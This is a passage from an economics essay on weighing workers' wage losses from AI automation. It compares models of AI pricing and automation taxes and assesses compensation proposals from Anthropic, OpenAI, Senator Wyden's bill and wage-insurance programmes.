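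Stability has the opposite effect, because the company measures wage losses in percentages. A fall from $30,000 to $20,000 counts the same as one from $120,000 to $80,000, so each dollar the higher earner loses gets a quarter of the weight of a dollar the lower earner loses. Preventing a 1 percent fall costs customers four times as much for the higher earner, so the company does it mostly for the low-paid. The stability weight therefore gives no particular reason to protect the well-off.

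### Counting lost dollars double

Someone who would give extra weight to well-off workers' losses would probably use λ, which applies to dollars, instead of a penalty on percentages. λ can replace the stability weight in the planner's version of the formula. If a dollar of lost pay counts λ times as much as any other dollar, and everyone's dollars otherwise count equally, the best price depends on how cheap the AI is.

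| Cost of the AI, as a share of old pay | Best markup with λ = 2 | Pay that was $120,000, with λ = 1 | The same, with λ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | Not worth selling | $96,000 | $120,000 |
| 50% | 5% | $60,000 | $63,000 |
| 20% | 0.3% | $24,000 | $24,100 |

Counting losses double (λ = 2) can keep an AI off the market if it is only slightly cheaper than people, because it has to cost less than about two-thirds of the old pay to be worth selling. With λ = 1.3, it has to cost less than about nine-tenths. Once the AI costs half as much as the worker, the extra weight saves the worker only $3,000 of a $60,000 fall in pay. When the AI costs a fifth as much, the extra weight saves almost nothing, although the fall is far larger.

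This happens because raising the price is an inefficient way to protect pay. When the AI does four times as much work as people, customers have to pay about $5 more to keep workers' pay $1 higher. Most of the extra goes to the company, and some customers buy less. Lehr and Restrepo found the same pattern with their own weights. When the AI could do the work at 20 percent of the cost of labour, companies that were concerned for workers charged nearly the same prices as companies that weren't.

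Their calibration is optimistic about current AI. At a standard monopoly markup, it implies that output per worker rises 2.4 times, compared with a doubling in studies of writing tasks and a 15 percent rise in customer support. Loss weights matter most when AI is only a little better than the workers it replaces, as in customer support.

### Assumptions that could change the prices

The company's stability term counts only wages and leaves out the benefit of cheaper services to workers whose pay falls. Lehr and Restrepo justify this on the grounds that people notice their pay more than prices, but it overstates the loss to anyone who uses the AI's output. In an extension that measures pay after tax, a more progressive tax system weakens both concerns about workers, because the public budget covers part of the fall in pay.

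Like other weights based on past pay, the stability term also gives nothing to a 23-year-old whom no firm has hired.

A more serious omission is unemployment. Workers in the model either accept the lower pay or change jobs, and nobody spends a year without work. In German surveys, losing a job lowered life satisfaction about ten times as much as a pay cut like the worker's. Levy Yeyati's model of scarce retraining places gives a monetary estimate of part of this harm. When automation is displacing the most people on the slower route, one more displacement costs as much as 2.5 years of average earnings. About half of that cost falls on other displaced workers, who wait longer for a retraining place. An AI company that considered only the pay of the workers it replaced would miss the cost to these others.

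Five years after the peak, the cost to other workers falls from 1.29 years of earnings to 0.46, so delay has value even without loss aversion. Doubling the number of retraining places at the peak would cut the same cost to 0.31. The calculation values the free time of people who leave the labour force at 58 percent of their lost earnings, which looks generous for someone too young to retire. If that time were worth nothing, justifying the fast route would take a productivity gain of 12 percent, compared with 7.2 percent in the main calculation. Levy Yeyati uses estimates for the gain, based on OECD work, of about 4 to 9 percent.

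The assumption of a monopoly matters most for the recommendation to cut prices. When several companies sell the same AI, competition lowers the price even if they seek only profit. Lehr and Restrepo show that concerns about workers then become the main reason to depart from the market price. By their formula for competing sellers, four profit-seeking companies would charge a markup of about 8 percent, and six would charge the 5 percent that a planner with λ = 2 would choose. With more than six, the price would be too low by that standard, and a small tax could raise it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which Lehr and Restrepo use as examples, already compete.

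*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) reaches a harsher conclusion about competition. In its model, displaced workers spend less, which lowers the revenue of every firm in the sector. Suppose that replacing a worker who costs $100 saves a firm $70 but removes $35 of spending from the sector. A monopolist bears the whole $35 loss, so it automates less. When there are many firms, each bears almost none of the loss, and they automate twice as much as would be best for them as a group. Both workers and owners lose, so a tax on automation would be justified even if workers' losses were given no weight. The result depends on displaced workers spending more in the sector than owners do, and on few of them finding comparable pay elsewhere. If AI mainly makes services cheaper and the savings go to poor households, which also spend what they have, the lost demand would be smaller.

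A high AI price does not always protect workers either. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, which treats AI as an import, describes a possible "double harm" in which unskilled workers' real wages fall when AI becomes much cheaper and can fall again when a dominant seller raises the price.

### Where slowing automation helps

Other economists start from competitive markets, where machines sell at cost, and many find that a modest tax on automation is beneficial. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, studied the automation of routine jobs in the United States from 1985. The affected workers' incomes fell by 12 percent by 2000 before recovering, and only 2.7 percent of these workers moved to other kinds of work each year. In the model, a temporary tax raises their earnings while they are worst off and removes their whole loss, which equals 1 to 3 percent of their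 lifetime welfare.

This need not conflict with the same two economists' advice that AI companies should lower their prices. When machines already sell at cost, a small tax stops only the uses that were barely worth having, so society loses very little. A monopolist's price has already stopped many valuable uses, so raising it further does more damage. Slowing a technology's invention is also more harmful than a small tax, because the tax affects only marginal uses while slower progress makes every use more expensive. Lehr and Restrepo found that slowing technological progress would not increase the sum of everyone's utility, even without any tax.

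Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, give a different reason to slow automation. Displaced workers expect their pay to recover and would like to borrow in the meantime, but banks rarely lend to people between jobs, so an extra dollar is worth unusually much to these workers in the first years. Firms ignore this and automate as fast as the market interest rate makes profitable. In their model, the best tax increases the time that half of the automation takes from 16 years to 22. It makes workers in automated occupations 0.80 percent better off, other workers 0.19 percent worse off, and people who enter the labour market later 0.08 percent worse off. The overall gain is 0.20 percent, compared with 4 percent in a draft (Beraja and Zorzi 2022), so the size of the gain depends heavily on the details of the model.

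Because Beraja and Zorzi's argument is about credit, it covers a well-paid worker with a large mortgage and no savings, but not one who can live on savings for two years. The government could also help such workers directly, but giving them as much as the tax does would cost about $20,000 per affected worker in wage supplements, far more in total than the United States budgets for workers displaced by trade.

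Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, defend a tax on machines that widen pay gaps. An income tax treats people with the same income alike, whatever their skill. A tax on robots can raise the wages of people who compete with them, so less redistribution is needed through the income tax. Published estimates of the best rate are low, from 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value (Dizikes 2022, *Should we tax robots?*). The best rate may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot then affects wages less. The argument weakens, and may reverse, when AI mainly lowers high salaries, since a tax would then keep pay gaps wide.

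| Model | Tax or delay | When it helps | Does it cover a fall from $120,000 to $80,000? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lehr and Restrepo, on routine jobs | 7.5–10% for ten years, then phased out, reaching 1% by 2020 on the fastest path | Displaced workers become poorer than those who gain | Hardly, because the worker is still richer than the households |
| Beraja and Zorzi | About 5%, rising to 7% and ending after 25 years | Displaced workers cannot borrow | Only with little savings |
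| Costinot and Werning | 1–3.7% | Machines widen pay gaps | No |
| Levy Yeyati | 14.6 years of adoption rather than 4.4 | Retraining places are scarce | Yes, if the worker needs a place |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | A tax equal to the lost demand | Many firms compete and displaced workers spend less | Yes, whatever the worker earned |

These arguments depend on poverty, credit, queues or demand, not on λ being above 1. A planner who added a loss weight to them would raise the tax on account of everyone who loses pay, including people who need no help.

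*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual work, because the tax system has to preserve people's incentives. This finding does not depend on how much the workers mind earning less.

Slowing AI down may also be less useful than changing what companies build. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, look at what makes an innovation good for workers, including whether it helps people do their jobs or replaces them, and how much the affected workers earn. Steering innovation this way helps more where the safety net works badly. As technology lowers the value of labour, steering becomes more useful at first, but past a certain point it becomes less useful and governments do better to redistribute. Korinek is also a member of Anthropic's council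 (Hendrick, 2025, *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*).

Any tax on AI also has to define what it covers. South Korea's "robot tax", the best-known example, was a cut in the tax credit for investing in automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites evidence that it may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs, but it also cites doubts about whether governments can define and administer such taxes. Tax authorities can count robots, but it is harder for them to distinguish software that replaces a programmer from software that helps one.

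If a government could tax the gains well, it might not need a loss weight. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI can replace some workers and makes others more productive. In this model, a tax that keeps the replaceable workers at their starting wage always leaves everyone at least as well off, because total output has grown. The tax rate has to change as AI improves, and in some cases it rises throughout the transition. The government would also have to know which workers AI has affected. In their work on gradual change, Lehr and Restrepo note that it is costly to tell these workers apart from people who lost pay for ordinary reasons.

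## How AI developers and governments justify deployment and what they offer those who lose

The taxes and prices that economists recommend have an effect only if governments or companies adopt them. Meanwhile, AI companies are selling their products and governments mostly let them, so both have had to justify some people's losses. They almost never mention weights, but each kind of justification holds only for some values of λ and η.

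### Four reasons for going ahead

The simplest reason given for deployment is that total gains will exceed total losses. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduces the company's June 2026 proposals, says that AI "could generate unprecedented abundance", and that this may come with a fall in demand for human work that many workers cannot absorb. Taken alone, the argument sets λ at 1 and counts every dollar equally. It can still hold with higher weights if the gains are big enough, but how big they must be depends on who gets them. With logarithmic utility, a shareholder on $500,000 would have to gain $250,000 to make up for the worker's fall from $120,000 to $80,000, or $625,000 if the worker's loss counts double.

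Anthropic describes the challenge as making sure that the gains are widely shared, and does not make the stronger claim that the poor gain most. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers policy ideas for "ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone". If everyone did benefit, the weights would not matter, because a change that harms nobody passes the Pareto test, but some call-centre workers have probably lost already. If the poor did gain most, the households' gains in the numerical case would outweigh the loss for any λ below 4.8. For the poor to gain most, the savings would have to reach them, and the French firms that expect AI to raise productivity do not expect to cut their prices much.

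Companies and governments also argue that if they hold back, rivals will go ahead. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, says in Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* that in the competition with China over AI, "we need to win". Anthropic (2026) makes a similar argument about companies in its *Economic Policy Framework*, writing that a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market to those that do not".

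If the worker will lose $40,000 whoever sells the AI, the seller's decision causes no loss for λ to weight. But the decision usually causes some loss. Suppose one leading company could delay the fall in pay by three months. If it goes ahead, the worker loses $10,000 and the households get their $10,000 sooner, which is the original problem at a quarter of the size. The argument that someone else would sell the AI anyway therefore makes the stakes smaller without changing how to weigh them. If every company relies on that argument, all of them go ahead even if each would prefer that all slowed down. This is a good reason for a common rule, as Anthropic concludes. An American rule cannot bind a Chinese developer, but it could cover American employers that replace staff, whoever built the model.

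Finally, companies and politicians promise to compensate the losers. Anthropic says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share". Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, promises to "give families the wage security they deserve". Full compensation would leave no losers, so the choice of λ would not change the answer. With partial compensation, λ applies to the remaining loss, so the strength of this justification depends on how much the losers are paid.

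### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic sorts its proposals by how high American unemployment rises.

| Unemployment | Main proposals | Who could claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 5 percent, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that redeploy staff, easier entry to licensed occupations | Eventually all working-age adults for the accounts; displaced workers and firms for most of the rest |
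| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment benefits, aid to the hardest-hit industries, monthly payments for basic needs, rules on the pace of displacement | Displaced workers, and new entrants who cannot find a first job |
| Above any past peak | Benefits that converge on a common floor; possibly a basic income, public funds that own shares in AI, and new taxes | A large share of the workforce |

The payments for basic needs would cover a 23-year-old whom no firm has hired, as long as that person could document a period of job searching. Most weights and benefits that depend on past pay leave such people out. However, the payments belong to the middle tier, which is meant for unemployment near 10 percent, and young Americans in exposed occupations have already fallen behind without unemployment that high.

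The worker in the numerical case would also be unlikely to trigger the plan or get help from it. A pay cut from $120,000 to $80,000 in the same job does not raise the unemployment rate, and wage insurance would top up earnings only for people who lost a job and took a worse one. Anthropic recognises that people may keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse, and it asks governments to watch wages and labour's share of national income too. But it does not specify what level of either would call for action.

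The gap between the plan's upper tiers is also wide. American unemployment reached about 25 percent in 1933 and 14.8 percent in April 2020, so "historical peaks" could mean either figure. Unemployment might reach, say, 13 percent, putting millions of people out of work, and the plan would still treat them as facing a severe recession.

At the middle tier, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives that manage how fast firms displace workers, provided they apply to everyone, which is an unusual position for a company that sells the technology. The timing is a weakness because, in Levy Yeyati's model, the harm of moving fast comes from the queue for retraining places, which has already formed by the time unemployment reaches 10 percent. A rule that started when retraining places first ran short would prevent more harm, but it could delay cheaper services for a crisis that never came.

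Anthropic also states, "We are not seeking job displacement", and says it is working to prevent or minimise it. People often judge unintended harm less severely, but the company concedes that some displacement "may be an intrinsic consequence of the technology", so it foresees that workers may lose. The worker loses $40,000 whether or not the seller intended it, and neither λ nor η depends on intent. The statement would carry more weight if Anthropic named a level of displacement at which it would voluntarily raise a price or hold back a product. Instead, it offers to train its business customers' staff and to encourage those customers to use AI to do more with the same number of people.

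### An old wage as a claim that expires

In a long crisis, Anthropic would base unemployment benefits on past wages at first, then have them converge on a common minimum. It writes that after years of displacement, paying people in proportion to their old earnings is "harder to rationalize on fairness or fiscal grounds".

Anthropic gives no figures, so this example assumes that benefits start at half of past pay and move in equal steps to a $20,000 floor for everyone by the fifth year.

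| Year out of work | Used to earn $120,000 | Used to earn $30,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $60,000 | $15,000 |
| 2 | $50,000 | $16,250 |
| 3 | $40,000 | $17,500 |
| 4 | $30,000 | $18,750 |
| 5 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Five-year total | $200,000 | $87,500 |

In the first year, benefits under the scheme depend on the old wage, so the higher earner receives four times as much. By the fifth, they depend only on present need. If benefits tracked past wages throughout, the higher earner would receive a total of $300,000 and the lower earner $75,000. With a floor from the first day, each would receive $100,000.

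Much of the evidence on losses fits this shape, because the reasons for giving weight to an old wage mostly wear off. Disappointment fades as people get used to less, and the German estimates suggest it fades faster than in this schedule. Someone can sell a house or finish retraining in four years, though perhaps not in one. The harm of unemployment does not fade in the same way, since men in the German surveys were about as dissatisfied after several years without work as in the first. But that harm comes from lacking a job and falls on the $30,000 worker too, so it is no reason to pay the $120,000 worker more.

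A claim that expires protects older workers less well. A 35-year-old has time to build a new career before it runs out, but a 58-year-old probably does not, and has planned retirement savings around the old salary. A slower schedule for older workers would address this, but younger people would wait longer for a share of the same budget.

A benefit can become a reference point. People who receive $60,000 for a year may come to feel entitled to it and experience each later cut as a new loss. If loss aversion depends on expectations, a government that announces the full schedule of payments on the first day will cause less pain than one that cuts benefits when money runs short.

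The economist Ioana Marinescu makes a similar division in *Resilient by Design*. She proposes "AI Adjustment Insurance" with longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance if the disruption is brief, and an income guarantee if joblessness lasts. Unlike insurance, which replaces something a person had, the guarantee doesn't depend on what they had before. Both plans are difficult to apply because nobody can tell in the first year which kind of disruption has begun. Making everyone's benefits converge toward the same level the longer they are out of work avoids having to decide which kind it is.

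### Paying people who have lost nothing

In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for robot taxes and a national wealth fund, according to *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. OpenAI's version, a Public Wealth Fund, would pay citizens whether or not they had lost anything. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

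Unlike insurance, such a fund gives no weight to losses. In the variant where the shareholder gains $40,000, suppose there are also 40 households that still have $20,000 each, and a quarter of the shareholder's gain is taxed. The $10,000 could go to the displaced worker, raising their income from $80,000 to $90,000, or a fund could divide it equally among all 42 people, giving each $238. With logarithmic utility, the equal split does about four times as much good, nearly all of it for the 40 households. A planner would prefer to pay the worker only if λ were above about 4. The fund also spares officials from deciding who lost a job because of AI, one of the hardest parts of any targeted scheme.

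The comparison reverses when the loser has become poor. If the worker had no job and lived on $10,000, the same $10,000 would double their income and do about 1.4 times as much good as the equal split, even with no extra weight on losses. A few hundred dollars from a fund would hardly help such a person.

CSIS argues that when office workers stay out of work for long, their families face "a balance-sheet problem", because they spend their savings, draw on retirement accounts and put off buying a home. The loss then outlasts the gap in pay. This is a better reason to help well-off workers than their past salaries are, because it concerns how much they will have later. It supports insurance more than a fund, because the savings disappear in the first year or two and a dividend would come too slowly to protect those savings.

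The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* defends unemployment insurance over a universal income, arguing that the insurance already exists and that nobody yet knows which workers AI will hit. It also cites research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross on the automation of American telephone exchanges, which hurt the operators working at the time, while later generations of young people found other work. If AI worked like that, targeting aid at established workers would be right. So far, though, American payroll data suggest that the young are losing most.

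Anthropic's investment accounts resemble OpenAI's fund because they would eventually go to every working-age adult. They would start with young people entering work and workers in occupations exposed to AI, and holders could draw on them for retraining or moving. But the accounts would grow slowly. At a real return of 5 percent a year, $1,000 becomes $1,276 after five years and $4,322 after thirty. Anthropic concedes that the accounts would not cushion losses in the near term.

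### Whether the plans serve the companies

Some critics suspect that the proposals protect the industry. One writer at The Sling, a website on competition policy, says that "neoliberals, potentially at the behest of AI benefactors" have filled a gap left by legislators, and cites The Economist's call for public wage insurance as an example. The writer gives no evidence of such influence. Another article on the site expresses doubt that retraining will work any better than it did for workers who lost out to foreign trade, and argues for public jobs and for taxes on industries that cause mass job losses.

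Several details of Anthropic's plan suit Anthropic. The government would pay for wage insurance. The investment accounts, now limited to index funds, could hold shares in AI companies, which would give savers part of the profits and the companies many new shareholders. Two of the papers that the framework cites in favour of steering or slowing automation have a co-author who sits on one of Anthropic's advisory councils. The strongest measures are also the most distant. For the worst scenario, Anthropic lists taxes and payments as candidates but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

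But some of the company's proposals would cost it money. It lists levies on AI use as a possible source of public revenue, and a binding rule on pace would slow its sales. It has also committed $200 million to research on public policies and $150 million to a fellowship that helps people early in their careers bring AI's benefits to communities. Neither sum compensates anyone for a loss, and the fellowship probably also spreads the use of AI.

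Other companies ask for less. *Economic Stabilizers*, from the newsletter The Job, reports that Google endorsed eight bipartisan proposals in Congress, including ones to collect better data on AI's effects on jobs and to create tax credits for training in AI. Such training suits a company that sells AI but is of little use to someone whose skills AI has made worthless.

A plan that serves the company proposing it can still be a good one. Readers can assess each proposal by checking who pays and whether the company would accept a version that cost it more.

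### The Wyden bill and American insurance plans

On 23 October 2026, Wyden and three other Democratic senators published the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. The bill would set national minimum standards for unemployment insurance, create an allowance for jobseekers it doesn't cover, such as gig workers, and pay "Transition Wages" to people who retrain after losing work to AI (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions*, 2026).

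The formula for benefits is in the text of the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026). The weekly benefit would replace at least 75 percent of average weekly earnings in a person's best recent quarter, up to a state maximum. That maximum could not be lower than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. States would have to pay for at least 26 weeks. In a state with an average wage of $1,500 a week that applied exactly these minimums, the results would be:

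| Old salary | Weekly pay before | Weekly benefit | Share replaced | Paid over 26 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $30,000 | $577 | $433 | 75% | $11,250 |
| $60,000 | $1,154 | $865 | 75% | $22,500 |
| $120,000 | $2,308 | $1,000 | 43% | $26,000 |

The cap takes effect at a salary of about $69,000. Below that, the payment rises by the same amount for each dollar of lost salary, and above it, further losses add nothing. The formula therefore compensates people for losses, as a loss weight would, but the payment stops rising at roughly the point where they are better off than average. The bill keeps well-off workers from falling very far but does not preserve their salaries.

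Reports differ on how long the bill's retraining help would last. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, gives up to 26 additional weeks but also cites a Roll Call report of income support for up to two years. Ordinary benefits could run for 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent. The bill is unlikely to pass because Democrats do not control the Senate. Even if it passed, states could wait until January 2028 to apply the new minimums, too late for most people who have already lost work.

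The Trump administration is moving in the other direction. According to CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits*, a proposed federal rule would require applicants to make more job searches each week. Such a rule may push some people back to work sooner, but it would also make benefits harder to get for someone whose occupation is shrinking and who might be better off retraining than applying for more jobs.

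Outside Congress, the economist Robert Litan has argued for wage insurance for years. In *Wage insurance* (2016), he presented it as a measure both parties could support, with a net cost of several billion dollars a year and several times more in a severe recession. He has since published *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, which adapts the approach to disruption from AI.

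By a rough calculation, if a million people a year qualified and each received $5,000 a year for two years, two million would be drawing payments at any time, at a cost of $10 billion a year. That is about $60 a year for each of some 170 million American workers. Anthropic's whole $350 million would pay for about 13 days. If three times as many people lost their jobs, the cost would be $30 billion a year before any savings elsewhere, and the tax revenue to pay it would be falling.

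Others propose variations on the same insurance. The *AI Disruption Plan*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, favours federal wage insurance for workers in mid-career or later, because retraining alone may not restore their previous earnings. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, would have labour unions run jobless benefits and retraining, so that workers gain some say over how firms introduce the technology as well as money afterwards. That say could reduce the losses themselves, not just compensate for them.

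### Who would pay

American employers already pay more into unemployment insurance when they lay off more people, but the increases are often capped. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out that firms with many layoffs may therefore not bear the full cost of their decisions. Removing the cap would make a firm that replaces its staff with AI pay for part of their loss. But firms that expect to pay for each dismissal may hire fewer people, and weak hiring has hurt young people most.

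Wyden would raise money from data centres instead. A Senate Finance Committee (2026) white paper describes a tax on operators' gross receipts at a "low single-digit rate", alongside an end to several tax breaks. Its Democratic staff expect the tax to fall mainly on "those causing the data center boom and most able to pay". Because the tax is on receipts rather than profits, a 2 percent rate would take a fifth of the profit of an operator that keeps 10 cents of each dollar, and all the profit of one that keeps 2 cents. Operators with enough market power would pass some of the tax on to customers. Poor households would then help pay to compensate displaced office workers, because they would lose part of the savings they were supposed to get from cheaper services.

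Wyden's proposal is one of several competing Democratic approaches to AI. NOTUS's *Democrats' Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* counted about half a dozen, including a moratorium on data centres. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that tax experts from both sides of politics have mostly stressed neutrality. A neutral tax code treats different kinds of investment alike, so that tax does not decide what companies build. Ending special breaks for data centres could fit that principle, but a special tax on them needs a further justification, such as the harm AI does to people who lose their jobs.

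A token tax would target AI more directly. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and companies usually charge for them by the million. Anthropic lists levies on tokens, computing power or revenue among the possible policies for its worst scenario. A tax of $1 per million tokens would add 10 percent to the price of a model that costs $10 per million, but would triple the price of one that costs 50 cents. It would fall hardest on the cheap models that poor customers are most likely to use. A levy on revenue would take the same share of revenue from both models.

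None of these taxes can distinguish uses that replace workers from uses that help them, so they work better for raising money than for protecting jobs.

### Outside the United States

European Union law protects workers mainly through procedures. According to Ramamurti's *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*, the EU's AI Act classes many systems for hiring, evaluating or dismissing staff as "high-risk" and requires transparency, human oversight and risk management for them. The Platform Work Directive gives gig workers a right to understand and challenge algorithmic decisions, and requires human review of important ones.

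These rules may protect a worker whom a faulty program dismisses by mistake, but they do nothing for one whom a manager dismisses, after a careful review, because software now does the job well. They don't assign a value to lost income, so they involve no λ, and in effect they leave compensation to each member state's ordinary benefits.

Those benefits are generous in much of Europe and absent in many poor countries. Anthropic cites an International Labour Organization estimate that only 52 percent of the world's population has any social protection. The company says its principles apply globally, but its detailed proposals are for the United States. OpenAI's fund would pay citizens. A call-centre agent in Manila could lose a job to an American company's model, to the benefit of a client in Chicago, and have no claim under either plan. The agent may have the strongest need-based case for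 compensation of all the losers described here, and the least chance of receiving it.

### What wage insurance has achieved

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. Marketplace's *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption* (2024) illustrates it with a 52-year-old assembly-line worker in rural Tennessee. The American version was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. It paid people aged 50 or over half the gap between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. If the Tennessee worker had earned $40,000 and found a job at $30,000, she would have received $5,000 a year.

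Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared displaced workers just over 50, who were eligible for wage insurance, with those just under 50, who were not. The eligible workers found jobs sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The programme paid for itself because the government spent less on unemployment benefits and collected more tax.

Canadian and German studies, which Anthropic calls "less encouraging", are reasons for less enthusiasm. In the 1990s Canada ran a randomised trial of a more generous offer, which replaced 75 percent of displaced workers' lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. Howard Bloom and colleagues found a small increase in employment and almost no fall in unemployment benefits. Few people joined a German scheme for older workers that began in 2003, and Martin Brussig and colleagues found that it had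 no clear effect on employment.

The three results can differ so much because most of the money goes to people who would have taken a new job anyway. Suppose 100 people are eligible, the average payment is $8,000, and 50 would take a qualifying job without help. If the offer persuades 10 more, the government pays $480,000 for 10 extra jobs, or $48,000 each. If it persuades only 4, each extra job costs $108,000. A modest difference in how people respond therefore decides whether the scheme pays for itself. Canada's trial has the stronger design because it assigned the offer at random. The American study is more recent and covers older workers hit by foreign trade, who resemble established staff in a shrinking occupation more than they resemble the average jobseeker.

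If insurance does shorten unemployment, its main benefit may be the earlier return to work rather than the money. In the German surveys, a year without work lowered men's satisfaction about ten times as much as a pay cut like the worker's, so finding a job three months sooner would raise a man's satisfaction that year more than restoring his full old salary. But the insurance pays nothing to people who never find another job, and they suffer most.

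A programmer whose pay fell from $120,000 to $80,000 could not have used the American scheme, because it excluded people whose new job paid more than $50,000. Even the maximum payment would have covered only 1 percent of the $1 million the programmer would lose over 25 years.

### Compensation that winners could pay and compensation that they pay

It makes no difference to the test of potential compensation whether the winners actually pay. That indifference depends on giving losses no extra weight. Suppose that winners gain G, losers lose L, and winners pay back a share k of the loss. If every dollar otherwise counts equally, the change in welfare is

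(G − kL) − λ(1 − k)L

If losses count the same as gains (λ = 1), the share of losses repaid, k, cancels out, and the result is G − L whether anyone pays or not. If losses count double (λ = 2) and gains are one and a half times the losses, the change is worth making only if at least half the losses are repaid (k ≥ 0.5). A planner who gives losses extra weight therefore has a reason that Kaldor and Hicks lacked to insist on actual payment. With λ = 1.3, the same change is worth making without any payment.

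In practice k can be very small. A scheme that reaches 60 percent of the losers and replaces half their lost pay for two years of a ten-year loss has a k of 6 percent. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created more than 60 years ago, failed to reach many of the workers it was meant to help, with serious economic and political consequences. Eligible people also often don't apply for ordinary unemployment insurance because they find the rules confusing and the forms complicated, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*.

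Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition*, draw the opposite conclusion from this record, arguing that earlier programmes did "little to benefit those making the transition" while raising costs for everyone, and that new ones could leave millions of people idle. Their history is partly right, but it is as much a reason to doubt promises of compensation as to oppose compensation itself. If governments cannot deliver the payments, a planner with λ = 2 should be slower to approve changes that depend on them. The American wage insurance results also show that a well-designed part of a disappointing programme can work.

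The case for compensating well-off workers depends as much on who pays as on the amount. In the main case, compensating the worker from the households' savings would take money from people on $21,000 to raise the income of someone on $80,000. That would be unjustified under any rule that favours the poor, and with η = 1 even the first dollar would be justified only if λ were above 3.8. In the variant, taxing the shareholder to pay the worker is an improvement under any of these rules. So compensation for well-off workers makes sense when it comes from people richer than they are, and a consumption tax, or a levy that AI companies pass on in their prices, does not ensure that.

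### What a justification should answer

A count of who loses from AI should compare people's incomes with what they would have been without it, so that it includes graduates whom nobody hired. It should also include people in other countries. Anthropic's plan covers new entrants to the workforce only once unemployment is high, and the Wyden bill covers people in the United States. A developer could publish estimates of these losses, since it can see which tasks customers give its models. Anthropic already publishes usage data by occupation, but it does not link the data to specific losses in pay.

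The claim that everyone gains is too vague to check because it doesn't specify who gains or by how much. In the numerical case, the verdict depends on whether the poor households get at least 17 percent of the money, or 39 percent if the worker's loss counts double. A company that claims to help the poor could state what share of its savings it expects to reach them, then report the prices those households paid.

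Developers and governments can state the η and λ behind their justification, or at least the value of λ at which their conclusion would reverse. If they said the gains exceed the losses for any λ up to 4, a reader who preferred 5 would know exactly where they disagreed. If their justification depends on what rivals would do, they should say how long holding back would delay the loss.

Anthropic's "fair share" has no amount or date. Wyden's bill has formulas and a deadline but is unlikely to become law. One option would be to require payment before deployment. For example, a firm that automates a whole department could be required to put a year of the department's wages into a fund first. A worker earning $120,000 would then get $120,000, twelve times the most that American wage insurance paid. A cap like the one in Wyden's bill would leave more of the fund for lower-paid staff, who are hurt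 more by each dollar they lose.
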